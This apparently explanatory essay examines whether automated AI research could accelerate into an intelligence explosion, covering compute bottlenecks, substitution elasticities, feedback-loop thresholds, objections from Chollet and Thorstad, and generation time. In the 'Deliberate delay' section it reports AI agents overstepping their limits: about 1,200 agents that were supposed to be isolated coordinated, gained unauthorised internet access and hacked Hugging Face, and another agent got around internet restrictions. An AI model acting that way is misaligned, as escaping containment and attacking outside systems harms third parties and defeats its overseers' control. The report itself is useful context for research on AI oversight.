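Cunningham and colleagues account for quality by measuring effective AI labour as the number of copies multiplied by their capability raised to a power. With their tentative exponent, one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index is equivalent to 16 to 35% more copies. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, so one copy of the newer model would be equivalent to between 11 and 120 copies of the older one. The exponent comes from a 2023 study of how far extra computation when a model is used can replace extra training. Cunningham and colleagues consider the exponent out of date, and it does not account for work that the older model could not do in any number of attempts.

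The gap between the best and the typical human researcher is hard to measure. In 1957, the physicist William Shockley counted the publications of scientists at several laboratories and found that a few published many times more than most of their colleagues. He suggested that research output is the product of several abilities, such as finding a good problem, working on it effectively and knowing when to stop. A scientist who is 50% better than a colleague at each of eight such abilities would produce about 25 times as much. But publications are a crude measure, and successful scientists also attract more money and better students, so part of the gap is not due to ability.

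If Shockley was right that the abilities multiply, a single weakness can cancel most of the gain from many strengths. An AI twice as good as a typical researcher at seven of the eight abilities, but only a hundredth as good at the eighth, would produce about 1.3 times as much.

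## What limits research when AI labour is plentiful

Automated researchers speed up only the parts of AI research that researchers do. If 90% of the time that a project takes becomes instant and the other 10% keeps its old pace, the project goes 10 times faster, and no further improvement in the researchers can raise that figure. If half keeps its old pace, the limit is twice as fast. When a share *s* of the time stays fixed and the rest goes *k* times faster, the whole goes

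1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

times faster. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. With *s* at 10%, researchers who work ten times faster speed up the project 5.3 times, and researchers who work a thousand times faster speed it up 9.9 times.

The calculation assumes that the slow part stays the same size, which may be wrong. A team that has to wait for an experiment could think harder and run a smaller one, or skip it. Most of the argument about bottlenecks is over whether plentiful labour can make up for a scarce input in this way.

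### Computing power for experiments

The most discussed limit is the compute needed to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. If researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that wants the same research at the lowest cost will use σ% more compute per researcher. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

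In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each covered one company in one year. They took staff numbers from a business database, wages mostly from financial statements and job postings, and the price of compute from chip rental rates. They had no figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute.

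When they measured compute in these data as the number of operations, σ came out at 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. When they instead counted how many experiments near the size of a leading model the compute could run, σ came out at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

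The estimates give opposite results because computing operations became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. Over the decade, the companies' spending shifted from wages to compute. If compute is priced by the operation, they spent a growing share of their budget on something that was getting cheaper, so they were probably using it in place of labour. But leading models grew so quickly that the price of an experiment near their size rose faster than wages. The companies kept shifting their spending towards compute despite that rise, probably because they couldn't do without it.

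Neither estimate deserves much confidence. The assumption about research compute comes from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's 90%. An error in the ratio wouldn't matter if the ratio had stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that if it changed a lot, the second estimate could be badly wrong, because their assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance. For the first estimate, they describe the results of their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but when they calculated the price of compute differently, σ fell from above 1 to below it, from 2.58 to 0.89.

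Their formula shows how much depends on σ. If labour *L* and compute *K* have equal weight and both start at 1, research effort is

(½*K*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + ½*L*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*))^(*σ*/(*σ*−1))

The table gives the effect of multiplying labour by 1,000 while compute stays fixed, before any loss from duplicated work.

| σ | Increase in research effort | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
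| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.893 | 16 times | About 325 times |
| 1 | 32 times | No limit |
| 2.583 | 330 times | No limit |

At a σ of 0.5, the formula is the same as the bottleneck calculation with half of the work keeping its old pace. At 0.893, labour and compute are technically complements, but a company could still gain a great deal from automated researchers while far from the limit. Only the second estimate, which is close to zero, would defeat the argument for rapid acceleration.

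Chan and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. The limited data suggest that software improvements alone can't produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it is unclear whether they have to. Modellers often set the question aside. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, models only the compute that runs automated researchers and leaves experiments to future work.

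AI companies could learn much more about what limits their research by giving randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and compute and comparing the results. Cunningham and colleagues recommend this experiment but admit it would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

### Progress that depended on growing compute

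Compute may also limit which improvements are worth having. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

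Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target for text prediction and 29 times less to reach a harder one. When they extended this trend to 2023 training budgets, the advantage was 352-fold. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text added another factor of 3.7 at that scale. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain they could account for.

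Much of the apparently steady flow of new ideas may therefore be a single idea, the transformer, that became more valuable as companies trained larger models. With a fixed stock of chips, that source of progress would run out. Estimates of the return to research come from years when compute was growing rapidly, so they would then be too high for a laboratory whose compute had stopped growing.

The 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation. The largest network in these experiments had 29 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a leading model, and a small error in the trend makes a large difference to the estimate at that size. The study also covers only the period up to 2023, before companies began training models to reason at length.

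Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large scales, but suggest that this may be because companies kept buying more compute. A company with a fixed supply would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. This is plausible, but nobody knows how good those algorithms would be.

### Getting more from each experiment

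The most common reply to the compute bottleneck argument is that researchers can test ideas on small models. If a test at a thousandth of full size is just as informative, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests. Chan and colleagues cite two well-known studies of scaling laws, formulas that predict a large model's performance from that of small ones, as evidence that small tests can be informative.

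Those two studies also show how small tests can mislead. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues used small models to work out how a developer should divide compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that a larger share should go to text than the earlier study had advised. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of Kaplan's runs. The correction is the factor of 3.7 in the calculation by Gundlach and colleagues. They also point out that an algorithm might make small models worse and large ones better. A laboratory that tested only small models would discard such an algorithm.

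Even reliable small tests don't fully rebut Whitfill and Wu's argument, because human researchers already use them. The estimate of σ would change only if AI systems extrapolated from these tests better than people do, and kept improving.

AI could also choose experiments better. If 80% of a laboratory's experiments yield nothing useful, halving that share would raise the useful part from 20% to 60%, which is as good as tripling the supply of chips. The evidence that AI can do this is fairly encouraging. When Anthropic compared research decisions by Claude and by human researchers, Claude models released in 2025 did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. Chan and colleagues cite another study in which AI was sometimes more accurate than human experts at predicting which research ideas would work. These tests compare judgments about individual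 steps or ideas, so they don't show how much compute better choices would save over a whole research programme.

Fewer bugs would also save compute, since an error in the code can ruin an expensive run. How much is unknown, because companies don't publish how they use their experimental compute. AI models now write most of the code at the leading companies, but they still struggle with complex debugging.

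The last reply is that better algorithms let each chip do more. Whitfill and Wu note that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better algorithms, found changes that cut a language model's training time by 1%. If efficiency doubles, a laboratory can train two test models of a given quality with the chips it once needed for one. But the same improvement also makes its next leading model better, so a test at the new frontier uses as many chips as before. Efficiency gains therefore relieve the bottleneck only if experiments well below the frontier are informative enough.

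### Data

Training also requires data. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. People may also struggle to write useful demonstrations for an AI that is better than they are. In mathematics and coding, companies address this with reinforcement learning. The method suits parts of AI research better than it suits fields that rely on physical experiments, because an agent can change a training program and see whether it runs faster.

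Researchers disagree about how much past progress came from data. Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues that most algorithmic progress has been data progress, including better filtering of web text and the post-training material on which companies spend large sums. Gundlach and colleagues did not test datasets, but they cite a comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, although the creators of a newer one claim a tenfold gain. These differences are modest compared with the transformer's advantage in pre-training up to 2023, but post-training may be different.

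If Millidge is right, the consequences for automation are mixed. Better filtering of web text seems to give only a one-time gain. But AI systems could help design the exercises that models practise on in reinforcement learning, so a company with plentiful AI labour might be able to produce much of the data it lacks.

### Human judgement

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people, of whom 7 worked at leading AI companies, 4 used to work at one, 9 were academics, and the others worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in 5. Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate.

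Two of the researchers thought the main difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce ideas in large numbers. A doctoral student said this might last because a few ideas matter enormously and most are mediocre, whereas models tend to learn what is typical of their data. A researcher at an AI company thought human time would stop being a constraint once a model could reliably judge its own answers. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while the academics more often saw major obstacles.

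These counts show what came to mind in an open conversation, so they don't measure how serious each limit is. Only one author sorted the answers into themes. The interviews are also older than the AI models that did well in Anthropic's comparison of research decisions.

METR has since compared how much progress people and AI agents make, as spending rises, on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up. According to Cunningham and colleagues, agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. One would expect this if agents are good at picking easy improvements but poor at finding new directions. However, the result for agents comes from a single run on a single problem, and a newer model might level off later.

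If AI can improve only the parts of a system that are easy to test, the other parts will limit overall progress. For example, if the easily tested parts account for half the cost of training, making them free would double overall efficiency. Progress would then slow until AI or people could improve the other half.

### Friction inside the company

In *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay in Interconnects, Nathan Lambert argues that many small obstacles will keep AI from accelerating its own development as fast as people expect. He accepts that AI tools are abruptly changing engineering and research jobs, and he expects destabilising social change within a few years. But in his view, recursive self-improvement requires that models keep building new models, that each brings a bigger improvement than the last, and that the process doesn't lose efficiency. He thinks friction undermines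 these assumptions. As a company puts more agents and compute into a problem, more of the effort gets lost or repeated. He therefore expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

Lambert is probably right about the losses, but his condition is too strict. A company can waste most of its agents' work and still do research much faster. With a λ of 0.5 in the Jones model, a workforce 1,000 times larger loses 97% of its potential to duplicated work, and research still starts out 32 times faster. For his conclusion to follow, the losses have to be large enough to cancel the gains from having more and better agents.

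His prediction of linear progress is also hard to check, because the same progress can look linear on one scale and exponential on another. By the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use, each tripling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. If a company tripled its efficiency every year, its score on the index would rise in a straight line.

The Jones model leaves out some delays, such as waiting for approval or for access to another team's data. AI may shorten some of them, since Chan and colleagues count better research management among the improvements it could make. They also suggest that governments consider requiring companies to run some automated research on isolated networks, which would make the research safer but presumably slower. Direct evidence from inside companies, such as METR's search for bottlenecks at Anthropic, can test these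 arguments better than general reasoning.

### Chips and power

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. AI labour can't quickly raise that rate, because new chips and data centres take years to manufacture and build.

Shortages of power or capital could limit the supply of compute. Data centres need power, and in the United States local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion. That is a little over two years of Anthropic's compute spending at its late-2026 rate, so opposition has been an obstacle for the industry but hardly a hard limit. Investors, rather than customers, pay for most of what AI companies spend, so a loss of confidence could slow chip purchases well before electricity ran out.

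A company that buys more chips can't run more full-size experiments if its largest training runs grow as fast as its stock of chips. If it stopped enlarging its training runs and kept buying chips, it could run more full-size experiments every year. But it would give up the gains that appear only at larger scale, and the argument of Gundlach and colleagues implies that it might never discover some of them.

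### Deliberate delay

Companies can also choose to slow down, as some did in 2026. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated, gained unauthorised internet access and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause in training its most capable models after another agent got around internet restrictions, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

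These pauses were responses to particular incidents. Amodei went further that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare ways of slowing automated AI research before they need them. Their options include a cap on how much capabilities may rise in a given period and procedures for halting particular research work in data centres. They also warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except one it favours. Enforcement would also be difficult, and one company researcher told Field and colleagues that verifying compliance would be "a nightmare".

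A two-week pause delays later models by about two weeks, or less if other research continues. The same pause prevents more progress when research is faster, because two weeks of research at ten times the old pace achieve what used to take 20 weeks. Much longer delays probably require an agreement, because a company that stops alone falls behind its competitors.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that none of this happens on a large scale, so they don't predict a calendar date. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of an automated AI researcher by the end of 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and a 10% chance if companies or governments do. If the chance of a slowdown is 40%, the overall probability is

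0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34%.

The forecaster's median date is then later than 2027, even though their view of the technology hasn't changed. If a long pause does happen and 2028 begins without an automated researcher, that won't refute the full-speed forecast, because nobody will have tested it. The forecast still helps people decide whether to slow down, because it describes what to expect if they don't.

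## When improvement feeds on itself

An AI can speed up research without making it keep accelerating. Suppose a laboratory doubles its algorithmic efficiency every 12 months until a new AI model makes its research twice as fast. Efficiency now doubles every six months, and if nothing else changes, it will still double every six months ten years later. An explosion happens only if the laboratory's discoveries keep speeding up its research by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of making new ones.

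### Adding up the feedback

Cunningham and colleagues describe the process as a loop. Better algorithms let a company train a more capable AI with the same compute, and the more capable AI does more research, which leads to better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity. For example, if 1% better algorithms raise capability by 2%, and 1% more capability speeds up the discovery of improvements by 0.3%, then 1% better algorithms speed up discovery by 0.6% through the AI. The strength of the loop is the product of its elasticities, so one very weak link makes the whole loop weak.

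Existing algorithms also affect discovery directly. Researchers build on them, but they also represent easy ideas that nobody can discover again. If this direct effect has an elasticity of 0.5, the total elasticity is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. Progress accelerates without any outside help if

direct effect + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on discovery) > 1.

The threshold is one because growth is a percentage. If efficiency doubles and the laboratory then adds twice as much efficiency each month, the percentage growth is the same as before. There are three possible outcomes:

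- With a total elasticity below one, progress fades. At 0.8, a laboratory that has doubled its efficiency makes improvements 1.74 times as large each month, so its growth rate falls by 13%.
- With a total elasticity of exactly one, efficiency grows exponentially at a steady rate.
- With a total elasticity above one, each gain makes the next one come sooner.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses the researcher Ajeya Cotra's names for the outcomes on either side of the threshold, "fizzle" and "foom". In a fizzle, a laboratory still improves its AI, possibly much faster than before automation, but its growth rate declines.

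The elasticities can also change over time, so the condition may not hold next year even if it holds today. If a piece of chip-level code already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its speed, however capable the AI becomes. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows as AI exhausts the improvements it is good at finding.

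### When AI does all the research

Ord derives the simplest case from the Jones model, assuming that AI supplies all the research labour. If a better algorithm halves the compute that each copy needs, the company can run twice as many copies. Labour is therefore compute multiplied by efficiency: *L* = *K* × *A*. In the Jones model, efficiency grows at the rate *θ* × *L*^*λ* / *A*^*β*. Substituting for *L*, and multiplying by *A* to turn the growth rate into an amount, gives the improvement per unit of time:

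*θ* × *K*^*λ* × *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*)

If the company's stock of chips stays constant, only *A* changes, and the exponent 1 + λ − β is the total elasticity. It is the sum of the direct effect, 1 − β, and the contribution of the loop through AI labour, λ.

If λ is 0.6, which allows for a fair amount of duplicated work, a β of 0.5 gives an exponent of 1.1 and progress accelerates. If β is 0.8, so that ideas get harder to find more quickly, the exponent is 0.8 and progress fades. The available data can't reliably distinguish these two values of β, even though they lead to opposite outcomes.

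Eth and Davidson (2025) instead state the condition using the ratio λ/β, the return to research, which they call *r*. In these two examples *r* is 1.2 and 0.75. Both the ratio and the exponent pass one when λ equals β, so either one can be used to tell whether progress accelerates. They are different numbers, though, and Ord confusingly uses *r* for the exponent.

The exponent determines how fast progress accelerates, because each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1 − exponent) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months and the exponent is 1.5, the second takes 0.71 times as long, or about 8.5 months, and the third takes 6 months. Infinitely many doublings would take 12 / (1 − 0.707), or about 41 months.

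| Exponent | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 times | 20 years | No limit |
| 1 | The same | 10 years | No limit |
| 1.1 | 0.93 times | 7.5 years | About 15 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times | 3.3 years | 41 months |

An exponent slightly above one would be hard to notice. At 1.1, the first five doublings take 52 months, compared with 60 months at a steady pace. Efficiency would have to improve ten-billionfold before its growth rate was ten times the original. Long before that, the software might reach a limit on how efficient it can be. People often treat the condition as the dividing line between ordinary progress and an explosion, but a laboratory could pass it and see nothing dramatic for years. (Infinite efficiency is of course impossible, and other growth equations allow acceleration without a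 finite-time limit.)

### How explosive the estimates are

Chan and colleagues apply this model to estimates from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). The central estimates of λ/β for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models lie between 1.2 and 1.9. On average, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so the exponent is 1.39 and each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which matches the recent pace of software progress. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times faster than today.

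This is the most concrete quantitative argument for an explosion, but the predicted speed depends on a λ above one. That value is doubtful because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of research, so adding people makes each of them more productive. The ratio determines whether progress accelerates, but the speed depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ is 0.6 and the ratio stays the same, the tenfold acceleration takes about three years instead of 17 months.

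The ratio is also uncertain. Chan and colleagues give 90% ranges of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21 for the three fields, and the first two extend well below one. The data are much better for the chess program Stockfish, which has a ratio of 0.83, so its progress would fade.

Several biases might affect these numbers. Correcting for the rapid growth of compute during the period would lower the ratio. Most estimates leave out improvements made after pre-training, and including them would raise the ratio. Ho and Whitfill measured labour by counting paper authors, which could bias the result either way, depending on how fast neighbouring fields grew.

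The estimates also measure training efficiency, whereas the model depends on *inference* efficiency, which affects how many copies a company can run. Better training does make each copy more capable, but nobody knows how many extra researchers a given gain in capability is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the two rise in proportion, which they call potentially questionable. If research depends on rare talent, this assumption would understate the effect of greater capability.

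Ho and Whitfill conclude that the debate rests on weak data and misspecified models, and that experiments would be the best way forward. Other quantitative forecasts have similar weaknesses. A commenter on Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* complained that half the inputs to one of its estimates came from asking five employees of AI companies to guess, and worried that readers would mistake the formal presentation for evidence. The paper's probabilities are best read as what follows from Davidson and Houlden's guesses.

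### The loop at present

AI doesn't yet do all the research, so a company's present loop could be much weaker than the one in Ord's example. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation of how strong it is. They multiplied three quantities:

return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained from better algorithms

If the product is above one, acceleration sustains itself. They set the return to research at 1, their estimate from past growth rates. For the last term they used 6.5, the slope of a line relating models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to the logarithm of training compute. They assumed that better algorithms raise the score just as more compute does.

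A slope of 6.5 means raising the ECI by one point takes roughly 15% better algorithms. With a return to research of 1, a company gets 15% better algorithms from 15% more research effort. The loop therefore sustains itself if one extra ECI point raises research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching to the newer model made its research at least 15% more productive.

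No study has measured this directly. Cunningham and colleagues instead started from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff reported in a survey published in April 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. A gain of 9% per point compounds to about fourfold over 16 points (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4).

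| Uplift since February 2025 | Source of the figure | Gain per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | Low end of METR's 2026 survey of technical workers | 2% |
| 2 times | High end of the same survey | 4% |
| 4 times | Anthropic's staff | 9% |
| 9.4 times | What the condition would require | 15% |

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. METR's *Notes* summarizes Thomas Kwa's argument that coding agents alone give Anthropic's researchers a more than twofold uplift. He inferred this from Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. His result makes the 1.4-fold uplift in the table's first row less plausible for Anthropic, but it doesn't support a gain as high as 9% per point. Research output probably rises by less than these figures, because human labour is only one input to research.

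A different method also suggests that the loop is weak. If companies spend their research budgets efficiently, an input's share of the budget indicates how much research depends on it. Even with Cunningham and colleagues' highest estimate of how many extra copies one ECI point is worth, total research effort rises by 15% only if companies spend about half of their research budgets on running AI researchers. Companies don't publish this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low compared with spending on staff and experiments.

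### How firm the 15% and 9% are

The 15% threshold and the 9% estimate could each be wrong by enough to reverse the comparison. The threshold depends on the return to research, and published estimates of algorithmic progress would put it anywhere between about 7% and 42%. At the low end, 9% would already be enough. Gundlach and colleagues also found that algorithms helped large models more than small ones, which adds further doubt because better algorithms and more compute might then affect the index differently.

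The 9% is also an average over more than a year, whereas the condition depends on the gain from the *latest* point. If, for example, the first eight of the 16 points had no effect on productivity and the last eight produced the whole fourfold gain, the average would still be 9%, but each recent point would have added 19%, which is above the threshold.

The gain per point has probably risen. Cunningham and colleagues note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did, as one would expect when a tool goes from useless to useful. They also cite OpenAI's report in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI is unlikely to have made this shift if it thought the models contributed little. But faster growth in this use of compute also means that research effort is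 growing faster than the calculation assumes. If algorithmic progress doesn't speed up to match, the return to research is lower than 1 and the threshold is higher than 15%.

In a note for METR, Cunningham and colleagues call their calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They find no overwhelming evidence for any particular bottleneck and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues agree that the loop has been below the threshold but think newer AI systems are probably approaching it.

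METR's November estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed came after this calculation. The estimate doesn't show that the company has passed the threshold, since a loop with a strength below one can still make research much faster, and the company's computing power was growing at the same time. Estimating the loop's strength requires separating the effect of better AI from the effect of more chips and staff. Cunningham and colleagues have asked companies to publish how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers, which would help.

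### Feedback through chips and money

Eth and Davidson model a single loop, in which AI writes software that improves the AI. They assume that AI has fully automated this work and that the stock of chips stays constant. These assumptions make the model easy to use, because its result depends only on whether λ/β exceeds one. But the model leaves out other ways AI could speed up its own development.

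In *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues develop a theory of connected feedback loops. For example, AI could help design better chips, which would run more AI researchers. Two loops that would each fade alone can accelerate when connected. Suppose that a 1% improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.8% and chip research by 0.3%, and that a 1% improvement in chips speeds up chip research by 0.8% and software research by 0.3%. Each loop alone falls short of the 1% speedup needed for acceleration, but if both technologies improve by 1%, research on each speeds up by 1.1%, which passes the threshold. In more complicated networks, growth accelerates if the dominant eigenvalue of the feedback matrix, a single number calculated from all the connections, exceeds one.

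According to Chan and colleagues, an explosion is possible in principle under this theory even if some tasks remain hard to automate, as long as companies automate both software and hardware research quickly enough. The remaining human work slows research, but its share keeps shrinking. They add that nobody has data on which tasks will stay difficult, so it is unclear whether automation would be fast enough.

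Revenue can also create a feedback loop, since a more capable AI earns more money, which pays for chips and data that help produce a still more capable AI. This doesn't require AI to transform the whole economy, because a single company can buy more chips when its own revenue rises. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. In their extended model, this feedback adds to the feedback through algorithms, so the total can exceed one even if the contribution from algorithms alone is below one.

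The broader theory therefore makes an eventual acceleration easier to reach than Eth and Davidson's model does, but it is less informative about a sudden one. The loops it adds depend largely on building chips and data centres, which is slow. It also requires more data. Cunningham and colleagues count five additional elasticities to estimate just for the economic loops, and there is little direct evidence of how much capability raises economic output.

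### Chollet's objection from the history of science

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, argued against an explosion in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He pointed out that science is already a self-improving system, because its discoveries give scientists better instruments, faster computers and more knowledge to build on. Yet in his judgment, physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, even though the number of researchers doubles every 15 to 20 years, which means it grows six to tenfold in 50 years. He attributed the lack of acceleration to ideas getting harder to find, the difficulty of coordinating larger fields, and the longer training each new scientist needs.

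The history he cites does show that feedback alone isn't enough, but that may be because ideas became harder to find too quickly or because discoveries did too little to increase research effort. A breakthrough in physics doesn't create more physicists or make them think faster, whereas in the automation argument, better algorithms do the equivalent of both.

Chip research shows why the distinction matters. The data from Bloom, Jones and colleagues give it a return to research of about 5, far above the threshold. Progress was nevertheless steady, because doubling the density of chips did not double the number of chip researchers. If it had, the same equation would have produced a rapid acceleration. (As Chan and colleagues note, Bloom and colleagues measured research input by spending, which includes equipment as well as labour. The return to adding only researchers would be lower.)

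Chollet has a better point about computers, since they did become exponentially faster and scientists did use them. One likely explanation is that computers sped up only the calculations, while people still had to choose the problems and interpret the results. This answers his objection in the case of a fully automated laboratory, but it is also a reason not to expect too much from a laboratory in which AI does most of the work and people do the rest.

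He also argued that intelligence depends heavily on its surroundings. No human brain has ever designed a more intelligent one by itself, and people achieve what they do because they inherit a civilisation's knowledge and tools. This is a strong objection to the idea of a lone program that rewrites its own code, but a weaker one to the idea of a company with millions of AI workers. Those workers would start with nearly everything people have written, use the same software and equipment as the human staff, and share what they learn. Together they could become more capable even if no single copy could design its successor alone.

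### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad makes a more systematic case against the claim that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence. Besides bottlenecks and physical limits, he emphasises that good ideas get harder to find, using chip research as an example. Because the acceleration would have to continue for so long, there would be a lot of time for diminishing returns to stop it.

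Diminishing returns don't settle the question, because the condition already allows for them. In Ord's example, any β above zero means ideas get harder to find, but progress still accelerates as long as β is less than λ. Thorstad's use of chip research also fits his argument poorly, since chips are the case in which returns diminished slowly. The point about duration is harder to answer. A ratio above one today could fall below one after a few doublings, and Chan and colleagues accept that it must eventually do so because computation has physical limits. With their central estimates, efficiency has to improve about 360-fold before progress is ten times faster, so the ratio would have to stay above one for eight or nine doublings.

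Signs of this problem have already appeared on a small scale. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares a research agent to a robot that helps to pick apples, which can easily clear the low branches but may not be able to reach the high ones. METR's NanoGPT experiment, in which agents made quick gains and then levelled off, fits this description. If successors only find the same easy improvements faster, the feedback loop fades. For it to continue, each generation must also find improvements that the last one couldn't, and one model's plateau can't show whether that happens.

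Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in hardware tends to produce only linear growth in what computers can do. In chess, for instance, each doubling of computing power adds roughly the same number of rating points. The Epoch Capabilities Index shows the same pattern. Growth this slow may seem to rule out an intelligence explosion.

But the points have no natural scale, and the loop depends on how much research each one adds. If every point raises research output by the same *percentage*, linear growth in points becomes exponential growth in research. If every point adds only the same fixed *amount*, the percentage gain shrinks and the loop eventually fades. The available figures don't show which is closer to the truth for AI beyond the human level, where no company yet has a record of how much research an extra point adds.

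Someone who accepts Thorstad's standard of evidence can still reasonably prepare before it is met. Chan and colleagues argue for preparing because the stakes are high and the evidence, though preliminary and mixed, is consistent with an intelligence explosion. Their argument requires a much lower probability of an explosion than a confident prediction would.

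## How long it takes to build each new generation of AI

Most models of the feedback loop assume that every discovery speeds up research immediately. In a real laboratory, a better training method does little to speed up research until the company has trained a model with it and put that model to work. Ord calls the time between an AI system and the better one it helps to build the *generation time*, by analogy with epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. He argues that modellers have neglected it, although it largely determines how explosive the loop can become.

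He compares the loop to a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker, so the sound gets louder each time round. If the microphone and loudspeaker are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, which is short enough for a smooth curve to describe the rise well. In AI development, each step can take months or years.

### Fixed and shrinking cycles

Suppose an AI's capability starts at 1 and grows by the square of its current value per generation time. If growth is continuous, each gain immediately speeds up the next, and capability passes every finite number within one generation time. If gains arrive only at the end of each generation time, capability instead goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806.

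Ord's main result is that capability can't become infinite in a finite time if each generation takes the same amount of time to build, however large the gains. Only a finite number of generations fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Capability can become infinite only if the generation time approaches zero.

In the table, one laboratory always takes six months to build a generation and makes the enormous gains just described. The other builds each generation in half the time of the previous one but adds only one unit of capability each time.

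| Generation | Fixed cycle: finished | Capability | Shrinking cycle: finished | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Month 6 | 2 | Month 6 | 2 |
| 2 | Month 12 | 6 | Month 9 | 3 |
| 3 | Month 18 | 42 | Month 10.5 | 4 |
| 4 | Month 24 | 1,806 | Month 11.25 | 5 |
| 10 | Month 60 | A number with 209 digits | Month 11.99 | 11 |
| All | Never | No limit | Month 12 | No limit |

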